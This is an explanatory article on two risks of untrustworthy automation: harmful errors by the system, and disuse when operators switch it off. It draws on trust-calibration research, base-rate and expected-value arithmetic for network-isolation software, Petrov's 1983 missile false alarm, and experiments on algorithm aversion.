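# The two risks of an untrustworthy automated system: harmful errors, and operators who switch it off

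## What are the two risks of an automated system that cannot be trusted?

An automated system does part of a job that a person would otherwise do, by selecting data, making decisions or controlling a process. Autopilots, air defence batteries and the software that guards a company's network are examples. Most automated systems have operators, who run or supervise them and can overrule them or switch them off. Operators who cannot trust a system face two risks. The system may do damage because of bad logic, meaning a wrong rule, threshold or learned model that makes it act wrongly even when the hardware works. Or the operators may switch it off, bypass it or ignore it, and lose its help when it would have done its job.

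Software that isolates infected computers shows both risks on a small scale. It monitors each machine on a network and cuts the machine's connections when its activity looks like an intrusion, so that the attacker cannot reach other machines. In automatic mode, it does this unless a person stops it. Suppose that one night it mistakes a large backup job for an attacker copying files and cuts off the server that takes the company's orders. No orders come in until somebody works out what happened. Now suppose instead that the staff, fearing such a mistake, had turned automatic mode off a month earlier. An intruder gets into one laptop at two in the morning and reaches the rest of the network before anyone looks.

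Whether the system's judgement is right or wrong, and whether the system is on or off, gives four outcomes.

| | The system's judgement is right | The system's judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System on** | It isolates an infected computer, and the intrusion stops there. | It isolates a healthy server, or it passes an infected computer as clean. This is the risk of harmful error. |
| **System off** | An intrusion spreads that the system would have stopped. This is the risk of disuse. | The healthy server stays up. Switching off has prevented an outage. |

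The operator must choose the row before knowing the column. Operators also learn more from one bad outcome than from the other. When the software shuts down a healthy server, complaints arrive within minutes and everyone knows which software to blame. When an intrusion spreads while the software is off, the staff blame the intruder and may never ask whether the software would have caught it.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

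The usual terms for these outcomes come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. For example, if a manager orders automatic isolation for every machine and gives the night staff no quick way to reconnect one, their only remedy is to switch the system off.

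Misuse and harmful error overlap but are not the same. Bad logic can cut off a healthy server even while staff are watching closely. Misuse adds a failure to step in. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, describes two cases of misuse. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. The review also gives an example of disuse, in which some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and the mills lost part of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

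Calling something disuse implies a judgement about gains and losses. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) define a rational decision maker as one who relies on an automated aid when doing so increases gains or reduces losses. Failing to rely on the aid in that situation is disuse, and relying on it when ignoring it would do better is misuse. By this test, switching a system off is sometimes right. Staff who shut down an isolation tool that mostly cuts off healthy machines are in the bottom right cell of the table. Telling them apart from staff in the bottom left cell requires knowing how often the tool is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

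The terms originated in work on cockpits and control rooms, but researchers now apply them to newer systems. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, for instance, uses them for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the line between them

Trust is roughly the operator's willingness to depend on the system, while trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that dependence for a given task.

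Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes the intention to rely on the system or not, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

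*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a joint effort of the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and other US bodies, adopts a definition of trustworthiness as a system's real competency to perform its functions, given the authority it has and the consequences of what it might do. The same detection model may therefore be trustworthy enough to send an alert to a technician but not nearly trustworthy enough to disconnect the order server on its own.

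Lee and See plot an operator's trust in automation on the vertical axis against the automation's capability, or trustworthiness, on the horizontal axis. Trust matches capability along a diagonal line that rises from the corner where both are low. They call this match calibrated trust, and it leads to appropriate use. The area above the line is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability and may lead to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, where trust falls short of capability and may lead to disuse.

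Calibrated trust can be low. An operator who thinks poorly of a poor system sits on the line, near the bottom left corner, and is right to leave the system off. The diagram also shows why better engineering alone may not end disuse. Improving a system moves it to the right, but if the operators do not notice the improvement, they end up further below the line than before and lose more by leaving the system off. A persuasive sales campaign for an unimproved system moves its operators straight up, possibly past the line and into overtrust.

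Lee and See add two measures of how finely trust tracks capability, resolution and specificity. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust, so operators treat a good detector and a mediocre one much alike. Specificity has a functional and a temporal form. Functional specificity is high when operators trust separate functions separately, for example by leaving automatic isolation on for laptops, where the software does well, and off for servers, where it does badly. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next, for example on a night when a scheduled software update makes every machine on the network behave strangely. The table above treats reliance as either on or off, which Lee and See acknowledge is a simplification, because real systems have many modes and operators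 often rely on them by degrees.

The diagram has no axis for the operator's own skill, although operators compare a system with what they think they could do themselves. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite earlier research in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. They also stress that trustworthiness influences trust without determining it, since some people will refuse even the most trustworthy model and people often trust models that do not deserve it. Drawing on psychological studies, they hypothesize, in a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, that trust and distrust are two related but separate dimensions, so an operator could be willing to rely on a system and also alert for reasons not to. If they are right, a single vertical axis from distrust to overtrust merges two attitudes that a good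 operator needs together, though it remains the more common way to draw the problem.

### Unreliable systems and unproven ones

An unreliable system and a reliable one can look the same to operators if nobody has shown them or their managers that the reliable one works. Only the unreliable system does unusual damage while it is on, because it cuts off healthy servers often enough to matter, but operators may switch off either one.

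David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research body that serves the US government, distinguishes three terms in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). A system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. It is trusted if those people are willing to rely on it. It is assured when the authorities who regulate its use have enough justified confidence in it to authorise it for specified contexts. Tate compares machine learning with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. Prudent authorities would keep heavy traffic off a strong bridge if nobody had measured its strength. Tate expected the use of AI systems to be limited in the same way, less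 by their trustworthiness than by people's ability to establish it.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, had asked for both things five years earlier. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the board wanted designers to make autonomous systems operate in a trustworthy way and to make it straightforward for people to determine whether a deployed system is working reliably and within its competence. If designers meet only the first demand, the system is reliable but nobody can confirm that it is.

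Some developers have given up performance to build systems that people can trust. *Artificial Stupidity*, a July 2017 article in Breaking Defense, gives two examples. The helicopter maker Sikorsky wanted the flight automation of its MATRIX system to fail only once in a billion flight hours, and wanted to be able to prove it. Its engineers therefore ruled out machine learning methods that seemed to work but that they could not verify, and chose software that always gives the same output for the same input. In one contest, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, allowed only analysis programs that could explain their reasoning in plain English. IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, put the loss of performance at 20 to 30 percent, but said that analysts actually adopted the tools. His figures come from a conference talk about a single program, but they illustrate how a weaker tool can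 be more useful than a stronger one if people are more willing to use it.

Tate's third condition blurs the division between the person and the system because it makes the people part of the test. He cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection rates in clinical practice. By Tate's definition, a system that its intended operators routinely switch off is not trustworthy, even if its logic never fails. Lee and See would call the same case distrust of a capable system. The choice of words affects who has to act. Tate's definition makes disuse a fault for the designer to anticipate, while a reader of the diagram might conclude that the operators only need better information.

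### How one error leads to the off switch

The risks of harmful error and disuse are linked, because a single visible mistake can cause operators to abandon a system that is right most of the time. Summarising earlier research, Hobbs and colleagues write that people tend to begin by assuming that automation is perfect, that this excess trust erodes quickly with any error, and that people are more sensitive to errors by a machine than to errors by another person. They cite a study of pilots in which one pilot said that a single mistake by the automation would probably make pilots turn it off and lose its advantage. This is only one pilot's prediction, but it agrees with other research they cite, in which frequent false alarms led pilots to deactivate critical alarm systems.

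In the isolation case, the software would cut off the order server because of a backup job, and the staff would learn that it cannot tell a backup from a theft, as they had assumed it could. They would then infer that if the rule is wrong about backups, it may be wrong about other things. Lee and See regard this kind of inference, from a system's behaviour to its inner workings, as a normal part of how trust forms. Where functional specificity is low, the doubt would spread from the faulty rule to the whole product. The staff would turn off automatic isolation for laptops too, although it has never made a mistake there, and it would still be off when the next intrusion started on a laptop.

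This reaction is sometimes reasonable. Staff have good grounds for doubt if the software has isolated three machines and one was healthy, but very little if it has isolated a thousand and got one wrong. However, they remember the outage and may never see the record of correct isolations, which they need to judge how common such errors are.

Over time, false alarms cause most of this damage. Parasuraman and Riley list them as a common cause of disuse, and attribute them to designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering the base rate. The base rate is how often the real threat occurs among everything the system examines. When real threats are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

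### The two-sided point in defence writing

Military writers discuss both risks but often emphasize disuse, since accidents caused by machines already get plenty of attention. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017), a set of slides by researchers at the Air Force and Army laboratories, argues that in many cases human distrust of automation "is the killer". One of its two cases is Auto-GCAS, a ground collision avoidance system for fighter jets, which pilots fiercely resisted. The other is the 2015 crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen. The crew took off at night in fog and soon became disoriented. They set up the automatic hover function but did not engage it until far too late.

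The helicopter case supports the thesis less firmly than the slides' title suggests. Brill and colleagues ask why the crew were reluctant to use the automation, but their slides offer no evidence that distrust was the reason. A disoriented crew might engage an automated function late because they do not realize how much danger they are in. The presenters also do not recommend automation as a general solution. They list complacency and the loss of manual skill among its lasting problems, and note that imperfect systems can erode trust. Their version of Lee and See's diagram labels overtrust as "error" and undertrust only as "inefficient", which seems too mild given that the presentation is about deaths.

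Breaking Defense made the argument for a wider audience two months later. Its article opens with cases of too much trust, including Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft, then turns to the opposite danger. If software is too complex, opaque or unpredictable for its users to understand, the article warns, "they'll just turn it off" and do the work manually, or try to. People cannot respond to a cyberattack in microseconds or coordinate a defence against a massive missile strike in real time. The article gives no data on how often users switch such systems off, but it points out that the harm from doing so depends on whether the people who take over can do the job at all. A pilot who disconnects a sound autopilot on a clear day can still fly the aircraft, while a technician who disables automatic isolation has no manual way to match its speed.

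## When does switching a system off cost more than leaving it on?

Staff can work out whether the isolation software is worth leaving on if they know how often it errs and what its errors cost. They first need its precision, the share of its alarms or actions that concern real threats. Precision depends on the base rate, b, and on two other rates. The hit rate, h, is the share of real threats that the system catches, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless events on which it acts anyway. Bayes' theorem, a rule for reasoning from evidence back to its likely cause, combines them:

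precision = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

When threats are rare, almost every case the system checks is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are threats to catch.

### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

The false-alarm rate can be very different from the share of alarms that are false, though people easily confuse the two. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy ones, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flags 9,999 who are well, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

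Axelsson then applies the formula to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of about 66 percent. Cutting the hit rate to 70 percent lowers precision only to about 58 percent. Raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers precision to about 2 percent, even with a perfect hit rate. The figures are assumed, but wherever threats are rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

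A trial that contains many threats can therefore make a system's alarms seem more reliable than they would be where threats are rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports an experiment in which student pilots used a simulated traffic display with a collision alert that was right 75 percent of the time. In one condition, 46 of the 80 aircraft were on a conflicting course, and 36 of the alert's 46 alarms were correct, a precision of 78 percent. If only one aircraft in a thousand were on a conflicting course, fewer than three alarms in a thousand would be correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

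### What a system is worth while it is on

Low precision does not settle whether to switch a system off, because stopping a real threat may be worth far more than a false action costs. To weigh the benefit against the cost, staff can calculate the expected value of leaving the system on. They multiply the number of real threats it stops by the benefit of stopping one, V, and subtract the number of false actions times the cost of one, C. For N events:

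value of leaving it on = N × (b × h × V − (1 − b) × f × C)

In an invented example, a network produces 10,000 events, of which 10 are real threats. Stopping a threat gains 100 units and a false action loses 1 unit. System A catches 99 percent of threats and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so on average it stops 9.9 threats and takes 99.9 false actions. Although only about 9 percent of its actions are right, it gains 990 units and loses about 100, for a net gain of about 890. Switching it off is better only if a false action loses more than about 9.9 units.

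The same sum gives a general test for when disuse is rational. If nobody would stop any threats with the system off, operators should leave it on when

precision > C ÷ (V + C)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 percent. System A's precision is well above that, so staff who switched it off because nine in ten of its actions were wrong would be making a costly mistake. If each false action took down the order server and cost 50 units, the required precision would rise to 33 percent, and they would be right to switch A off.

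The base rate can also change the answer. If only one event in 10,000 were a real threat, system A would take about 100 false actions and stop about one threat, for an overall loss of about 1 unit. The same software can be worth leaving on at a bank that intruders attack constantly but not at a small firm that they rarely attack.

### Why the better system can deliver less

A second system, B, catches only 85 percent of threats but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If both systems are always on, A is worth about 50 units more. But suppose A's staff tire of its false actions and leave it on only 60 percent of the time, while B's staff leave theirs on 95 percent of the time. Multiplying each system's value by the share of time it is on then makes B worth more.

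| For 10,000 events, 10 of them real threats | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats stopped if always on | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| False actions if always on | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| Precision | 9% | 46% |
| Value if always on | 890 | 840 |
| Cost of a false action above which switching off pays | 9.9 | 85 |
| Share of time on (assumed) | 60% | 95% |
| Value delivered | 534 | 798 |

System A would have to be on about 90 percent of the time to match B. A buyer who compares the two in a test laboratory, where nobody can switch them off, will choose A and get less protection than B would have given.

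A and B could be the same detector at two settings, since a lower threshold for action catches more threats but produces more false actions. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. Even if they are right, a low threshold can lead to a worse result if the false alarms make operators switch the detector off.

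The shares of time in the example are assumptions, though a difference in that direction is plausible. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, writes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help them. But more false alarms do not always make a system worse in use. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better with it. To know whether B beats A, a buyer has to measure how much use A loses.

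Multiplying by the share of time A is on also works only if threats arrive evenly. Staff who switch A off at night, when nobody is there to undo its mistakes, may be switching it off when most intruders come. If A were on for 60 percent of the hours but only 30 percent of the threats came then, it would deliver about 237 units instead of 534.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation so far gives a switched-off system a value of zero, which assumes that nobody could catch an intruder without it. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a fuller comparison, which requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for both the human and the automation. Suppose that the staff, working by hand, would stop four of the ten threats and take five false actions. Their work is worth 395 units, so system A adds 495 units to what they could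 do alone, and switching it off is better only if each false action loses more than about 6.2 units. If they could stop nine threats with the same five false actions, their work would be worth 895 units, and they would do slightly better without A, even though A is worth 890 units by itself.

Manual work also narrows the gap between the two systems. If staff who stop four in ten threats cover the hours when the system is off, A and its staff deliver about 692 units, and B and its staff about 818. The figure for manual work has to be measured on the people who will take over, after they have been working with the automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, whom designers usually leave in charge of abnormal conditions. Staff who have not traced an intrusion by hand for a year may do much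 worse than they did before they had the software.

Operators rarely know error rates as exactly as in the example. A system that has examined 300 harmless events without a false action could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Hit rates are harder to establish because real threats are rare. If a system catches nine of the ten threats in 10,000 events, its true hit rate could be from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. At 55 percent, system A would still be worth about 450 units, so its staff should leave it on. But they could not tell whether it was better than B.

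Uncertainty about error rates matters most where one error could be ruinous. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) makes this point about AI in nuclear decisions, where an error can do great harm and people cannot be certain that an AI system's assessment is correct because they do not normally know how it reaches its conclusions.

A system's average results can look good for a long time before such an error occurs. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 false actions by system A cause a loss of 1 unit each, but one shuts down a hospital's life-support monitoring and causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss per false action is then about 11 units, and A loses about 109 units overall for every 10,000 events. The disaster would happen only about once in 100,000 events, and until then staff records would show a gain of about 890 units for every 10,000. An organisation that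 could not survive the disaster might also reasonably refuse a system with a positive expected value. Sheridan and Parasuraman therefore discuss decision criteria other than expected value.

False actions that come in clusters do more harm than the same number spread out. A technician can easily reconnect three healthy laptops a day. But if a software update makes a hundred machines look infected within a minute, the system may isolate all of them at once and stop the whole company's work. Clusters can also mislead the people interpreting the alarms. Five alarms from one sensor may all have the same cause and provide little more evidence than one, whereas alarms from five independent detectors provide strong evidence.

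Attackers can deliberately change a system's false-alarm and hit rates. An attacker who learned to make harmless events look suspicious could raise system A's false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 10 percent, and its false actions would then do slightly more harm than its correct ones did good. The staff would have to put up with constant outages or switch the system off, and either would benefit the attacker. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during a building's normal working hours, when staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax. He also warns that an attacker may gradually train a self-learning detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal, which would lower the hit rate without any visible sign.

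### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. He recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert at its highest level of reliability. He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he had been right when nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later.

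Petrov doubted the alarm for several reasons. He believed the United States would start a war only with a massive attack of far more than five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he told the BBC that such a strong and clear signal made him suspicious. Even so, he was never sure the alarm was false, and 30 years later he put the odds at 50-50.

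The five alarms probably came from a single fault, so the later ones did little to confirm the first. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the positions of the satellite, the sun and the main US missile field in Montana, and found that the three were in line when the alarm sounded. Their best guess is that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which looked for the hot gases of a missile launch. As different clouds caught the light, the computers reported further launches.

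Even at 50-50 odds, Petrov had good reason to reject the alarm. Confirming a false alarm might have helped to start a nuclear war, while rejecting a real one would have left Soviet leaders less time to respond. That lost time could have been very serious, but Forden and colleagues estimate that the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so radar would still have revealed his mistake before the missiles arrived.

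Accounts differ on whether Petrov prevented a war. The BBC says the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if he had passed the warning on. Forden and colleagues find it unclear who had authority to launch at the time, and think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre, and Soviet planners probably intended to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Either way, Petrov was right to distrust the alarm, because there were no missiles.

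### Why a good outcome does not prove a good rule

People still cite Petrov's decision to argue for human control of automated weapons. A September 2026 Arab News article on AI in war credits his defiance of protocol with preventing a mistaken nuclear strike. But an officer who rejected every alarm without looking at the evidence would have made the same decision that night. Since real attacks are so rare, that officer could have a perfect record for decades and fail only on the day of an attack. In the invented example, a technician who cancelled everything system A did would be right 91 percent of the time but lose about 890 units of value.

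A good rule has to work whether or not the threat is real. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles would have failed against an attack that did begin with five. Checking the radar was better because it would have worked in both cases, since real missiles would eventually have appeared on it.

The outcome also depended on who was on duty. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* describes an American false alarm in which the safeguard was a routine procedure. Someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet attack into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain control centre in Colorado, and missile crews prepared to launch. US leaders discovered the mistake when they checked the raw satellite data, as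 the standard procedure for assessing a threat required. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit that viewed the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not blind both views at once.

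## Why do operators switch off systems that would have helped them?

Staff act sensibly when they switch off a system whose false actions do more harm than it prevents. But people also reject systems that perform better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer forecasting errors. A survey cannot show how much of that difference the algorithms caused, since well-run firms might both forecast better and adopt new methods sooner. Experiments are more informative because the researchers know how well the system performs and control what people see of its mistakes.

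### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

When an alarm sounds, operators decide whether to act. While it is silent, they decide whether to get on with other work or keep checking for themselves. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and depending on its silence "reliance", a word that has a broader meaning elsewhere.

Ideally, operators' responses to alarms and to silence would depend on different facts about the system. Operators should act more readily on alarms when precision is high, meaning that few alarms are false. They should relax during silence if it nearly always means that nothing is wrong, which stops being true when the system misses threats. If isolation software never missed an intruder but often flagged backup jobs, operators should verify its alarms but wouldn't need to look for intruders while it was silent.

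Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge on the same screen, and pressed a key whenever the gauge's value left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a gauge failure. One group had no aid. The other three had a voice alarm, which was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third. Both imperfect alarms were right on 60 percent of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

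| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the aid caught, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in the 40 trials without a failure | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time to report it after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| How well students told failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
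| Correct alarms that students agreed with | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silences that students agreed with | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students who had experienced them took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid acted on its rare alarms at once, watched the gauge themselves the rest of the time, and caught 95 percent of the failures it missed.

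The results for reliance were less expected. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have given the joystick their full attention whenever the aid was silent, but they kept the target in place less accurately than the students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses damage only reliance. One explanation they offer is that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that operators come to regard the aid as generally error-prone, without distinguishing false alarms from misses.

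They also suggest that students were looking at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. This is quite plausible given the experiment's design. In the false-alarm group, an alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a student who glanced at the gauge beforehand was preparing for something almost certain to happen. Operators who go hours without an alarm have less reason to look early. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006), which reports an earlier experiment with simulated drones, found that the effects of false alarms on compliance and of misses on reliance were relatively independent. The evidence that false alarms make people slow to act on alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people distrust silence.

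False alarms did less harm to the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment. Even the alert with more false alarms had a precision of 72 percent, compared with 56 percent for the false-alarm aid in the gauge experiment. That may have been good enough for the pilots to tolerate its mistakes.

### The 75 percent estimate

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed earlier experiments to find out how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the review found that people do better without an aid that is right less than about 75 percent of the time. The gauge experiment fits this estimate, since neither of the aids that were 60 percent reliable improved on having no aid.

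The figure is hard to apply outside the laboratory. Both imperfect aids in the gauge experiment were right equally often, yet one did much more harm than the other. The share of correct judgements depends on the base rate. If one event in a thousand is a real threat, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9 percent of the time but misses every threat. The figure also depends on how well people would do without the aid, which varies from task to task.

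The estimate also does not predict when operators will switch a system off. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people may keep relying on an aid that falls below the threshold, even though they would do better to ignore it. This is misuse, so it does not explain disuse, where operators reject a good aid.

### Seeing the system make a mistake

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. An algorithm here is any evidence-based formula or rule. Their 2015 paper, *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people do this partly because they have seen the algorithm make mistakes.

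In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They predicted how well real past students had done relative to their classmates, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw how the model's forecasts for 15 students compared with the real results, another made its own forecasts and saw how those compared, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

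Participants would have earned more with the model, an average of $1.78 against $1.38. Yet those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them.

The researchers repeated the test with a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, where people's error was nearly twice the model's. As before, seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, both in a study of 410 people and in a repetition with 1,036. Among only those who had seen the model outperform the human, the effect was statistically significant in the larger study but not in the smaller one. The effect remained in a further study of 354 people, where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own work cannot be the whole explanation.

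Participants reacted differently to the model's mistakes than to human mistakes. In the first study, the control group rated its confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while people who had seen the model's forecasts rated theirs at 2.49. Human forecasts had larger errors, but seeing them lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

High expectations may explain some of the disappointment. In the largest study, people in the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it managed 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, and participants managed about 2. But even participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction were less likely to choose it after seeing it err, though most still did. Of those who had seen its forecasts, 55 percent chose it, compared with 63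 percent of those who had not.

The participants' reaction was also partly reasonable. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means they missed the five-percentile target more than eight times in ten. People who watched the model were right to conclude that it was not very accurate, but should have concluded the same about the human forecasts. They also believed that people are better than models at learning from mistakes, which is true when the model is a fixed formula. Isolation software that mistakes a backup for a theft will do so again at the next backup unless somebody changes the rule, whereas a technician who made that mistake would probably remember it.

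How much people depend on automation also varies with how noticeable its errors are, according to research cited by Wickens and Colcombe. For example, any technician can see that the nightly backup is harmless, so software that isolates the backup server looks stupid.

### Confidence in one's own skill

Operators who compare a system's performance with their own can misjudge either one. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of terrain, each shown for three-quarters of a second. About half contained a soldier. After each decision, the students saw the answer of a computer program that searched the photograph for contrasts. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even when the researchers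 had told students that the program had done far better, 81 percent chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by two of the same researchers and other colleagues, 67 percent of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of the soldier experiments said they trusted the program less than themselves. Others gave reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, 17 percent of those with a computer aid and 44 percent of those with a human aid said they felt they ought to earn the reward by their own performance. A technician guarding a company's network has less reason to care about earning credit fairly, so the 81 percent figure may overstate how often professionals would refuse a better aid.

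The timing of the program's verdict also made a difference. In another version of the task, students saw the verdict before they decided. They then made errors 27 percent of the time when the program was wrong and 13 percent when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as too much dependence on the program, although photographs that fooled the program may also have been harder for people. It is still plausible that people use advice as a shortcut when they see it first, but judge it against their own answer when they have already decided.

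Easy tasks seem to encourage overconfidence. In one of the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the correct answer. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants under stricter rules and less likely to choose the model, though both groups had about the same confidence in the model. Operators may likewise judge their manual work by routine days and switch a system off before a day when they need it.

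Expertise does not necessarily prevent disuse. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about the subject used a decision rule less and performed worse as a result. Better feedback can correct how people compare a system's performance with their own. Dzindolet and colleagues report that showing students the program's superior results, after each photograph or at the end, reduced disuse.

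### No visible reason for an error

People who do not know why a system made a mistake cannot tell where it will make the next one. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied this in three more experiments with the soldier-detection task, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

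An explanation can limit the damage by telling operators which cases to doubt. If staff know that the isolation software reacts to large file transfers, they can expect errors during backups and still trust it when it flags an unfamiliar program on a laptop. But in the experiments, explanations increased dependence on the aid even when that dependence was unwarranted. An operator who hears a convincing reason for an error may keep relying on an aid that makes far too many of them.

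### Workload and habit

Operators have a reason to switch a system off when it adds to their workload. Each false alarm interrupts whatever the operator is doing, and an operator who has stopped believing the alarms may still have to check every one. Heavy workload from other tasks usually makes people use automation more. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment with flight simulation tasks in which people depended too much on an automated monitor when they had two other tasks to do by hand, but not when monitoring was their only task.

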